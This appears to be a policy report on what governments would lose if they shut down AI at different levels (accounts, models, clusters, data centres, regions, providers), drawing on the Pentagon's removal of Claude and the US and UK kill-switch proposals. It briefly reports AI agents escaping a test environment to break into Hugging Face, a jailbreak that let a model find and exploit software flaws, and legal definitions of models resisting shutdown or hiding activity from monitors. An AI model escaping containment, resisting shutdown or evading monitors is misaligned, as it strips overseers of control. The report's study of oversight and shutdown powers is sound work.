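Azure Government works in a similar way. Microsoft's *What is Azure Government?* describes physically isolated data centres and networks in the United States. Azure Government uses the same underlying technology as ordinary Azure, so a software flaw could affect both. The two clouds' networks also connect directly. When Microsoft first offered OpenAI's models to government customers, their systems in Azure Government reached the models over Microsoft's private network. Under that arrangement, shutting down the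 site that hosted the models would have removed the AI features but left the agencies' records in place.

Microsoft has since added OpenAI models to Azure Government. *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government* lists the models by region, so advanced AI and government records now share those regions. Some agencies may still rely on AI hosted outside their own cloud. An AWS post covers accessing commercial AI from GovCloud for criminal justice systems, which suggests that some police software works this way.

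An agency would struggle to move from an ordinary region to a government one in a crisis. Microsoft tells customers, for example, that they can't transfer stored monitoring logs from Azure to Azure Government. They would have to set up the service again in Azure Government, along with anything else that has a different login and address there.

### Secret, top-secret and disconnected clouds

Customers can reach GovCloud over the public internet, but Amazon's regions for classified work are air-gapped. Amazon opened its first top-secret region in 2014. This was probably the copy of its cloud that the CIA had commissioned. It opened its first secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region of each kind. Microsoft also runs secret and top-secret clouds, but it tells customers to ask their account teams which services these include.

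Kahn is right that JWCC and the Pentagon's project to connect its sensors and commanders use the same companies as banks and ride-hailing apps, but his claim that they run on the same commercial infrastructure goes too far if it means the same buildings. Classified work runs in the air-gapped regions, and sensitive unclassified military work can run in GovCloud, which is approved for it up to Level 5. The strike on Amazon's Bahrain site may therefore have missed most of the American military work that Iran gave as its reason for the attack. Kahn notes that nobody has publicly established whether the strike affected any of that work.

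An air gap affects both why a state might shut down a site and what it would lose. An AI model in a top-secret region can't easily reach the power grid or the banks, so the state has less need to cut it off to protect the public. But the gap doesn't protect other systems inside the region. If an agency's AI tampered with intelligence files, the agency might have to shut down the region that held them, and it could temporarily lose both the AI and the files.

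Company announcements often leave unclear how far apart two systems are. In June 2026 AWS launched a secret cloud for defence contractors, with the arms maker Northrop Grumman as its first partner. According to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026), contractors will use the same infrastructure as the Defense Department, but in a physically and logically isolated environment. That could mean separate buildings of the same design, or locked cages in one building. A contractor's AI would be much easier to separate from a military database if they were in different buildings.

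Disconnected government clouds are smaller air-gapped systems that a company supplies for one customer, such as those the Navy ordered from Google and Oracle. It is not clear whether the Navy's systems include advanced AI. Disconnected clouds could keep running if the supplier's public sites shut down, at least until they needed repairs or updates. AWS Outposts, by contrast, are racks of Amazon equipment in a customer's own building that depend partly on services in an AWS region. A ministry with an Outpost could therefore lose part of a system if the government shut down a distant AWS site.

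### State-owned centres and campuses built for AI

As far as is publicly known, the Daejeon centre held no advanced AI, so cutting off commercial AI sites would have affected it only if its systems depended on outside services.

However, some other state-owned sites are becoming AI sites. NVIDIA announced seven new systems for Argonne and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories, including Solstice, which has 100,000 GPUs. The government could switch off Solstice without forcing a company to do it. Scientists would lose research time, but there is no sign that it would hold tax records or passport applications.

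Other campuses, at the opposite extreme, are built almost entirely for AI. The AI company xAI is developing one in Memphis that will house more than half a million Nvidia GPUs, according to TechIntelPro. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Kahn. There seems to be no public record of either hosting an essential government system.

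A state would do itself the least harm by acting at these campuses, because it could stop a training run in Memphis without disrupting the tax service. This works less well once a company has released the model. Companies run copies in many places, including ordinary cloud regions, to serve customers quickly, and the state would have to stop those copies too. How much the state would lose therefore depends partly on how early it acts.

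| Type of site | Example | Is advanced AI hosted there? | Are government systems hosted there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary commercial region | AWS's regions in Virginia and Bahrain | Yes, at least in the larger regions | Yes, in several countries |
| Separate AI zone in a commercial region | Google's zone in Austin | Yes | Unlikely, apart from agencies' own AI work |
| Government region | AWS GovCloud, Azure Government | Yes | Yes |
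| Secret or top-secret region | AWS Secret and Top Secret | Yes, but the scale is not public | Yes |
| Disconnected government cloud | The Navy's systems from Google and Oracle | Unclear | Yes |
| State-owned administrative centre | Daejeon | Apparently not | Yes |
| State-owned research centre | Argonne National Laboratory | Yes, with more on the way | Mainly research |
| Campus built for AI | xAI's Memphis site | Yes | None publicly known |

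A "yes" in both columns means that sites of that type host both AI and government systems, but the two could still be in different buildings or regions.

### AI capacity in government clouds

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across GovCloud and Amazon's secret and top-secret cloud regions. Amazon said agencies would get more access to Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova models, along with the chips to train and run models themselves.

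Amazon also said it would break ground in 2026. Apparently no public report says that construction has begun, although the company publicised the ground-breaking in Indiana. The lack of reports may not mean much, since Amazon would have good reasons to keep the location of a top-secret data centre quiet.

On 26 August 2026, AWS and Nvidia announced plans for government "AI factories" (data centres designed around AI chips) with 100,000 GPUs. Edwards (2026) reported in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* that they are for secret and top-secret work. Amazon named no sites and gave no completion date for the government part.

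Even if each of the 100,000 GPUs drew 4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, together they would need 0.4 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon announced. They equal 5% of the 2 million GPUs that AWS plans to add worldwide in 2027 and 2028. Most of Amazon's AI would still run outside the government clouds, so a state could cut off much of it without disrupting them.

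Government systems are also moving towards the sites that host AI. Infobae reports that many of the intelligence agencies' systems had never moved to the cloud, and that AWS is offering up to $1 billion in credits to agencies that move them by October 2030. If the offer works, some older systems that shutting down commercial data centres could not affect today will be in AWS regions by the end of the decade.

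The clearest case of deliberate overlap is at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it announced a cloud with AWS for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). The cloud connects the laboratories and plants that design and make the weapons, and staff use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI.

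If something went wrong with the AI and the government had to shut down that whole cloud, weapons engineers would lose their shared tools, which would slow their work, perhaps badly. But the announced uses don't include launching weapons, and the laboratories and plants worked without this cloud until 2026. An agency that has only just moved a system may still have the old one, or at least staff who remember how to work without the new one.

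Even in a government region, AI and older systems may be in different buildings. Racks of AI chips need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers, so companies have good reason to put them in purpose-built buildings. Amazon said it would add the new capacity by building data centres. If the AI goes into the new buildings and the agencies' databases stay in the old ones, a state could cut off the AI without disrupting the databases, provided the databases don't depend on anything in the new buildings.

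### What is not public

Amazon may not know what it is hosting. AWS says it has no visibility into what its customers upload. It must know how many servers the Department of Agriculture rents, but that doesn't show whether they run food-stamp payments or a picture archive. The department would know what the servers do, but may not know which buildings they are in. Someone would have to combine the provider's records with the customer's to find out what a shutdown would stop, and no government is publicly known to have done this.

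The size of the overlap is therefore an inference, and it depends heavily on how many of a region's buildings host AI. Suppose a pensions system has copies in three zones, each in a single building, and needs at least two copies to work. Suppose a fifth of the buildings host AI, the company has placed the copies at random, and the state cuts off every AI building in the region. There would be about a 49% chance that at least one copy shared a building with AI, but only about a 10% chance that the system would lose two or more copies and stop. If half the buildings hosted AI, the chances would be about 88% and 50%.

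These figures are only illustrative, because companies don't place servers at random. The risk would be lower if companies kept AI in separate buildings, and it is higher for large systems, which are spread over many buildings and rely on other systems. Still, the calculation shows that a system can easily share a building with AI and survive losing that building, though survival becomes less likely as AI spreads through a region.

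## What would governments lose if the AI models alone were switched off?

A government can avoid the problem of shared buildings by switching off only the AI model. A pensions agency that used the model to summarise pensioners' letters, for example, would lose the summaries but still have the letters.

Shutting down the models alone could still do serious harm if officials had come to depend on them. In 2026 the American government made its agencies stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and later forced the company to withdraw a new model from all customers. These two cases are the best evidence so far of how much officials need the models.

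### What officials use the models for

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, which gives about three million military and civilian Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and about 80,000 users (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), and passed a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By 30 June it had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 custom AI agents, programs that use a model to do a particular job (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, Graham reported that about two thirds of eligible staff had used it in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

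The 1.5 million users in mid-June were probably everyone who had ever logged in, rather than "daily" users as Constantin calls them, since the total was only 1.7 million two weeks later. The September figure is stronger evidence of regular use.

Most of the known uses are office work. Staff have used GenAI.mil to write memos, make slides and draft recommendations for awards, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. If it were switched off, they would have to write their own memos, as they did until December 2025. Officials have also boasted of using it to produce reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that he could not use GenAI.mil inside his email or build agents with it. He may have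 meant agents that work across other programs, since 100,000 agents already existed.

The military also uses AI models on its classified networks, where Claude was the first model the Pentagon approved. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that military analysts use to organise satellite images and drone footage. Maven sent data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts did this work before they had chatbots, but more slowly, and in a war the target may move before they finish.

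Civilian agencies mostly use the models for writing and coding. Thousands of State Department staff use a chatbot called StateChat to summarise, draft and translate documents, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude for the more urgent work of reviewing possible attacks on its computers.

FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. This undercounts the agencies using Claude. The Treasury's inventory did not mention it, although about 100 Treasury engineers were using it, and the inventories leave out the Pentagon and national security work.

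The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen if an agency had no AI model at all.

| Use | Known users | Tasks | Without any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenAI.mil | Over 2 million in one week | Memos, slides, research, reports | Staff write and search for themselves |
| StateChat | Thousands | Summaries, drafts, translation | Slower work, with a queue for translations |
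| Coding at the Treasury | About 100 engineers | Writing software | New software arrives later |
| Veterans Affairs cyber centre | Not public | Reviewing possible attacks | Analysts check fewer alerts, or check them late |
| Maven | Not public | Sorting images, identifying possible targets | Analysts fall behind, perhaps dangerously in a war |

### Seven months to remove Claude

Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon was given six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. In early March the Pentagon also declared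 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

Some civilian agencies switched to other models within days. By 2 March the State Department had decided to run StateChat on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the health department had sent its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Straits Times' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*. State could do this quickly because it had designed StateChat to work with more than one model. But the replacement was older, with training data that ended in May 2024, whereas Claude's ran to June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). A diplomat who asked about an election held between those dates might get no answer, or a wrong one, unless she gave the chatbot a document about it.

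The Treasury said its engineers moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google. The Office of Personnel Management lost almost nothing because it was still testing Claude. But it was unclear whether two of NASA's chatbots had another model to fall back on. The health department switched off staff access to Claude before telling its divisions to work out which other systems depended on Anthropic.

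The military found it much harder. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors for an article that Military Times republished as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of the instructions and automated steps. Replacement software also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months.

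It took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, more than five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It was able to bring in replacements while Claude was still running, and in May it announced deals to put other companies' models on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies, and *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds Oracle as an eighth. Some had not yet signed formal contracts.

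Michael said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", but the BBC's sources said officials were still using Claude in early autumn, including for operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had reason to make the change sound smooth, and some of the BBC's sources had left the department. Palantir may have changed Maven's main model early but left some older automated steps running on Claude.

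The Pentagon probably needed less than seven months to replace Claude. Some staff deliberately delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end, and some were preparing to switch back. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, which was a bad time to replace a tool that analysts relied on. But the Pentagon could keep using Claude until each replacement was ready. An emergency shutdown would have left it without Claude from the first day until the replacements arrived.

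The Pentagon's slow removal of Anthropic's AI is the best evidence that dependence on AI can make a state hold back from switching it off. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer warned that enemies could exploit weaknesses in Anthropic's products, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She still gave commanders 180 days to remove the products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and offered exemptions where critical work had no alternative. If officials believed the warning, they judged that losing Claude immediately would be worse than running that risk for six months.

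They may not have believed it, though. The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody claimed that Claude was attacking military networks. Michael said Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). Officials who thought an AI system was tampering with missile defences would have had a much stronger reason to remove it the same day and accept the disruption.

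The withdrawal may not be complete or permanent. A California court struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other in September, and Anthropic is challenging that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic was meanwhile offering a newer model on its government platform (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026). When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he left room for other uses by replying "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

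### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government acted much faster against a model that hardly anyone depended on yet. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a model with stronger cybersecurity skills. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, it received an order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so to comply it switched both models off for everyone.

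The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. This let Fable 5 find certain software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* calls the order the first use of export controls on an AI model itself, rather than on hardware such as chips.

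The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Odnako's *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (2026) counts 18 days until the controls were lifted, while IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* counts 19 days until the service returned. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout, so customers could use those or switch to a rival. There seem to be no figures for how many customers chose each option.

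The suspension of Fable 5 is a weak test of dependence, because the model had been available for only three days. It is better evidence that a model shutdown can work as described. Fable 5 was also unavailable through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), and no data centre had to close.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a program that checks each request and passes it to Opus 4.8 if it resembles the jailbreak. Users complained that this happened too often. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its code-reorganising score from 73.6 to 38.4. Nobody has independently verified those results, and it isn't clear how much of the drop came from passing requests to Opus 4.8. If the results are roughly right,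 a programmer would notice the change far more than someone drafting a letter.

### When another model can take over

Moving work to another model is called fallback. Suppose the pensions agency's software sends each letter to a model with the instruction "summarise this in three sentences". To change models, an engineer sets the software to use the new one and checks that its summaries are good enough. The agency's stored letters stay where they are. The engineer may have to rewrite the instruction, because models respond differently to the same words. If the agency has built an agent that carries out 20 steps in a row, she has to check each step, since a small change in one could spoil all the later ones.

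Switching models therefore works best when an agency has already connected a second model and its security staff have approved it. The State Department had done this for StateChat, but the Pentagon had not done it for its classified work, and Michael later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". By about 1 September, GenAI.mil offered ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). If one company had to withdraw its model, users could open another the same morning.

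Having three suppliers would be much less useful if the order covered every advanced model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. That was an argument for leaving Fable 5 alone, but a worried government could have treated it as a reason to suspend them all. It is uncertain whether the emergency powers proposed in Britain and the United States would be used so broadly.

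Older models might still be available after such an order, as GPT-4.1 was for StateChat. Agencies could use them for most memos and translations if the companies still ran them and had enough chips for all the customers switching at once. If the order covered older models too, agencies would have to go back to people and ordinary software.

Governments can go back to working without the models only if the people and the software are still there. An office of 12 people who each write ten reports a week might use a model that doubles their speed. If the office keeps all 12 and uses the spare time for other work, losing the model means giving up that other work, but the office can still write 120 reports. If managers have cut the staff to six, the office can write only 60, and 60 people won't get the report they were expecting that week. The accounts of the Claude withdrawal mention frustrated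 developers and slower searches, but not offices that had too few people left to do the work.

Skills can disappear as well as jobs. One official told Vincent that he would not see any of his team about a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. He reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but someone who joins that team now may never learn to do the work without a model. Older software can be lost too. Pentagon staff could return to Excel in March because they still had it and knew how to use it.

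### Inconvenience or loss of function?

For most of the American government, losing AI models in late 2026 would be an inconvenience. An agency that did its work without chatbots in 2024 can probably do so again, more slowly. The civilian agencies that dropped Claude don't seem to have stopped providing any public service, but this is weaker evidence because most of them had other models to use.

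Military intelligence is the main exception. Officials kept using Claude during a war after their own department had called it a danger, which suggests that they would have lost something important without it, though it is hard to judge from outside how important. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. That estimate is probably generous to Claude, but if analysts lost even half their speed, they might find fewer targets or miss an attack, and the army would still function but with worse information. Cyber defence could be another exception, because attackers would still have their own AI models unless the shutdown covered those too.

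The Pentagon's dependence on AI models is growing quickly. GenAI.mil had about 25 times as many users in September 2026 as at its launch nine months earlier. Only about three million people are eligible to use it, so the number can't grow much further, and future dependence will come mainly from what they use it for. The Pentagon plans to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. It is also testing agents that do some of the paperwork for approving new software on military networks, according to Edwards. The agents should shorten the delays that slowed the replacement of Claude. But if the Pentagon came to rely on them and then lost all its models at once, it would also lose the quickest way of approving the software it needed to replace them.

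## How narrowly could a shutdown order be aimed?

Losing one AI model would mostly slow agencies down, while losing a whole cloud region could stop pensions, tax and identity services at once. A state trying to stop a dangerous AI would have several options between those extremes. The harm to its own operations would depend on which options would work and which the law allowed.

### Six ways to stop an AI

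Blocking an account is the narrowest measure. The AI company can do it remotely and needs to know only which customer is causing the trouble, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious software. No government system goes down unless the account belongs to an agency. If an intruder took over the pensions agency's account and the company blocked it, the agency's staff would lose their AI tools until they got a new account.

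Stopping a model takes it away from every customer. The developer and any cloud company that offers the model to its own customers have to shut it off. This works if those companies control all the machines that hold copies. Agencies lose the tools they built on the model but keep their records.

A cluster is a group of servers with AI chips, wired together so they can work as one machine. To power one down, the data centre's operator needs to know which racks the dangerous model is using, and someone has to switch them off through software or at the power supply. Every other model on those chips stops too, including any an agency was running there. The agency's databases, on ordinary servers in another hall, should keep working.

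Closing the building stops every government system in it, including those databases, unless the system has a working copy elsewhere. The operator can close it, or officials can go in and do it themselves if the law lets them. Whoever does it also has to shut down the backup generators.

The cloud company could cut off a region by shutting down all its buildings there, or telecoms companies could disconnect them from outside networks. Disconnection would leave the machines on and the data intact, so services should come back faster afterwards, but the AI would also keep running inside the region. With either method, only systems with a copy outside the region would stay available, so pensioners could not reach a pensions website hosted only there.

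The widest measure is to cut off a provider, either by closing all its sites or by forbidding customers to use them. A government can close only the sites on its own territory, but it can tell its own agencies and companies to stop using a foreign provider. In Britain this would disrupt much of the state. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a transcript of a Commons debate on 16 June, records the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins saying that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies.

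Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the same debate that she had spent seven years asking how dependent the government was on Amazon and Microsoft. Nobody tracks this across government, so a minister who cut off Amazon would not know beforehand everything that would stop. Onwurah added that Crown Hosting, the state's own alternative, held only 4% of the government's older systems.

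### An illustration with 100 government systems

The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company has a region with five buildings, and each building runs 20 government systems. A dangerous AI model runs on one cluster in one of the buildings, and nowhere else. The 100 systems have the following disaster recovery:

- 60 have no working copy anywhere else.
- 25 have a copy in another building in the same region.
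- 10 have a copy in another of the company's regions.
- 5 have a copy outside the company, for instance in a state-owned centre.

Each building has the same mix, so 12 of its 20 systems have no copy.

Ten of the 100 systems use the dangerous model. Seven use it for extras such as summaries and can work without it. The other three need a model to do their main job, but one has a second model connected and ready. Another system depends on a different, harmless model that runs on the same cluster. The systems that would fail without their models are all in the other four buildings, and none of them has a copy.

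| Measure | Systems that stop | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block an account | 0 | The account belongs to a private customer |
| Stop the model | 2 | They need the model and have no substitute |
| Power down the cluster | 3 | The harmless model stops too |
| Close the building | 15 | 12 systems in the building have no copy, and the 3 above still have no model |
| Cut off the region | 85 | Copies in the same region are no help |
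| Cut off the provider | 95 | Only copies outside the company survive |

The loss increases most, from 15 systems to 85, when a state can identify only the region and not the right building. If the state gave agencies enough notice to move the 25 same-region copies elsewhere, the loss would fall to 60.

The example assumes more disaster recovery than Daejeon had. Only 7.6% of the systems there had any, and at that share closing the building would stop 18 or 19 of its 20 systems instead of 12. The example also ignores dependencies between systems, which delayed South Korea's recovery. If one of the 12 lost systems were an identity database that 30 working systems in other buildings had to consult, closing the building would stop 42 systems.

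Counting systems also doesn't show how much each one matters. One of the two systems that stop with the model could be a tool that detects attacks on the government's networks, and a minister might give up a dozen archives to keep it.

### What the American bill would allow

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

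The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that sold another firm's model could also qualify, because the draft includes anyone who operates a system that incorporates one.

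These companies would have to be able to suspend an account, user or pattern of use; end access for everyone; stop the model from running; and shut it down. These steps all fall within the two narrowest measures. The draft does not mention clusters, buildings or regions. It lets the homeland security secretary order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, which "may include" the listed steps, so a lawyer might argue that it permits something wider. But the secretary can give that order only to the company responsible for the model, and a company that rents its servers cannot close the building they are in.

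The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a model resisting a lawful shutdown or hiding what it is doing from the people monitoring it. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, which includes a model changing its own safety restrictions without permission. This last condition is easy to meet because it does not require any harm.

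The draft bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which may rule out the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The damage happened on another company's computers, so lawyers could argue over whether it was still part of the test.

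A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Users would be told after the order was issued, so an agency might learn of it when its software stopped working. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

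The draft offers government services limited protection. It lists graduated steps, from slowing a model down to moving the work that depends on it onto "a backup system or an earlier version". For StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, that could mean running on an older model for a day. But officials would have to consider these steps, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, only when they wrote the general rules for companies. Any action the secretary ordered in an emergency would have to be in proportion to the incident, but the draft does not expressly require anyone to weigh what the order would disrupt.

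It also does not exempt models that the government uses. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who could speak up for analysts, but would not have to consult the Pentagon.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government step in earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Stopping a model during development should disrupt government work less, because few agencies would be using it yet.

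On 26 November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### What the British amendment would allow

A shutdown order under the British proposal could apply to buildings. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the proposal as a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential computer systems. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 other MPs from several parties supported it.

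UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The clause would not itself create the shutdown power, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to make the regulations.

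An emergency would exist when a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer system, that an AI in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". Shutting down a large data centre could also cause such disruption. A minister would have to judge whether the AI was likely to disrupt more services than the shutdown, and the clause contains no guidance on how to compare the two.

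The clause is narrower than its supporters describe. It applies only if a computer system is already compromised and the AI is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A company training a dangerous model in secret, for its own use, would apparently fall outside it. Yet Sobel told MPs that ministers could act on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), and that the clause would cover the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

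Under the clause, data centres that train or run AI would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown needed, keep a secure line to ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties could help public services, since an operator that had practised switching off its AI halls separately would be less likely to have to close the whole building. But the clause does not require the exercises to include the government's own agencies, so the pensions agency could find out during a real emergency that its backup did not work.

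If ministers believed that an operator was breaking these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off systems themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or order compensation. Computer Weekly reports that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown, but the text only requires officials to give written notice after they have acted, as soon as reasonably practicable. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have seven days to report it to Parliament.

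Nobody would have to warn the other organisations in the building, and the clause has no exemption for public services. The clause could also make an outage longer, because a data centre could not resume operations until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another one. If the order covered the whole building, the pensions agency would have to wait for this even if its own servers had nothing to do with the emergency.

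| | H.R. 9917 (United States) | NC12 (Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown | A compromised computer system, an AI that contributed to it and a catastrophic risk |
| Widest measure named | Shutting down a model | Shutting down data centres |
| Notice | The company tells users after the order | Officials tell the operator after they act |
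| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | To the High Court, after officials step in |
| Protection for public services | Officials must consider backups and critical infrastructure when they write the general rules | None |
| Status in late 2026 | In a House committee | Debated in the Commons in June; government opposed to a kill switch |

The bill evidently left the Commons without a shutdown power, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed one in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" to be used only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Sobel was meanwhile planning a separate bill that would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI.

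The government wanted different powers. Clause 43 of the bill already let ministers give national security directions to the organisations it regulates. The government then proposed a power to give "vendor-related directions", listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). This would let ministers order an essential service provider to stop using or disable a supplier's product if its use put national security at risk.

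If a water company used a foreign AI service to control its pumps, a minister could order the company to disconnect the service, wherever the AI was running, but would have to allow a reasonable time for the work. Such a direction could be very narrow, because it can apply to one product at one customer. Sending these directions to every important customer of one cloud company would amount to cutting off that provider. Either way, the AI would keep running for everybody else.

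On 19 October the government added an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither article describes the amendment as a power to shut anything down.

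### The argument over shutdown powers

Supporters in both countries say the state should not have to improvise in an emergency. Sobel told MPs that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" and that most of the public would be surprised to hear it. The campaign group ControlAI, which worked with him on the clause, also backs the American bill. Its page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his warning that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argues that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders.

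Moran makes a more modest case for the American bill in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. He says AI should keep advancing, but people should keep the ability to control what they build.

The comparison with a nuclear strike matters for the five-step argument. If Sobel is right about the danger, almost any loss of government systems would be worth accepting, including all 95 in the example above. But a minister would have to decide while the danger was still uncertain, and would probably find it much easier to picture losing the pension system than a disaster that had never happened.

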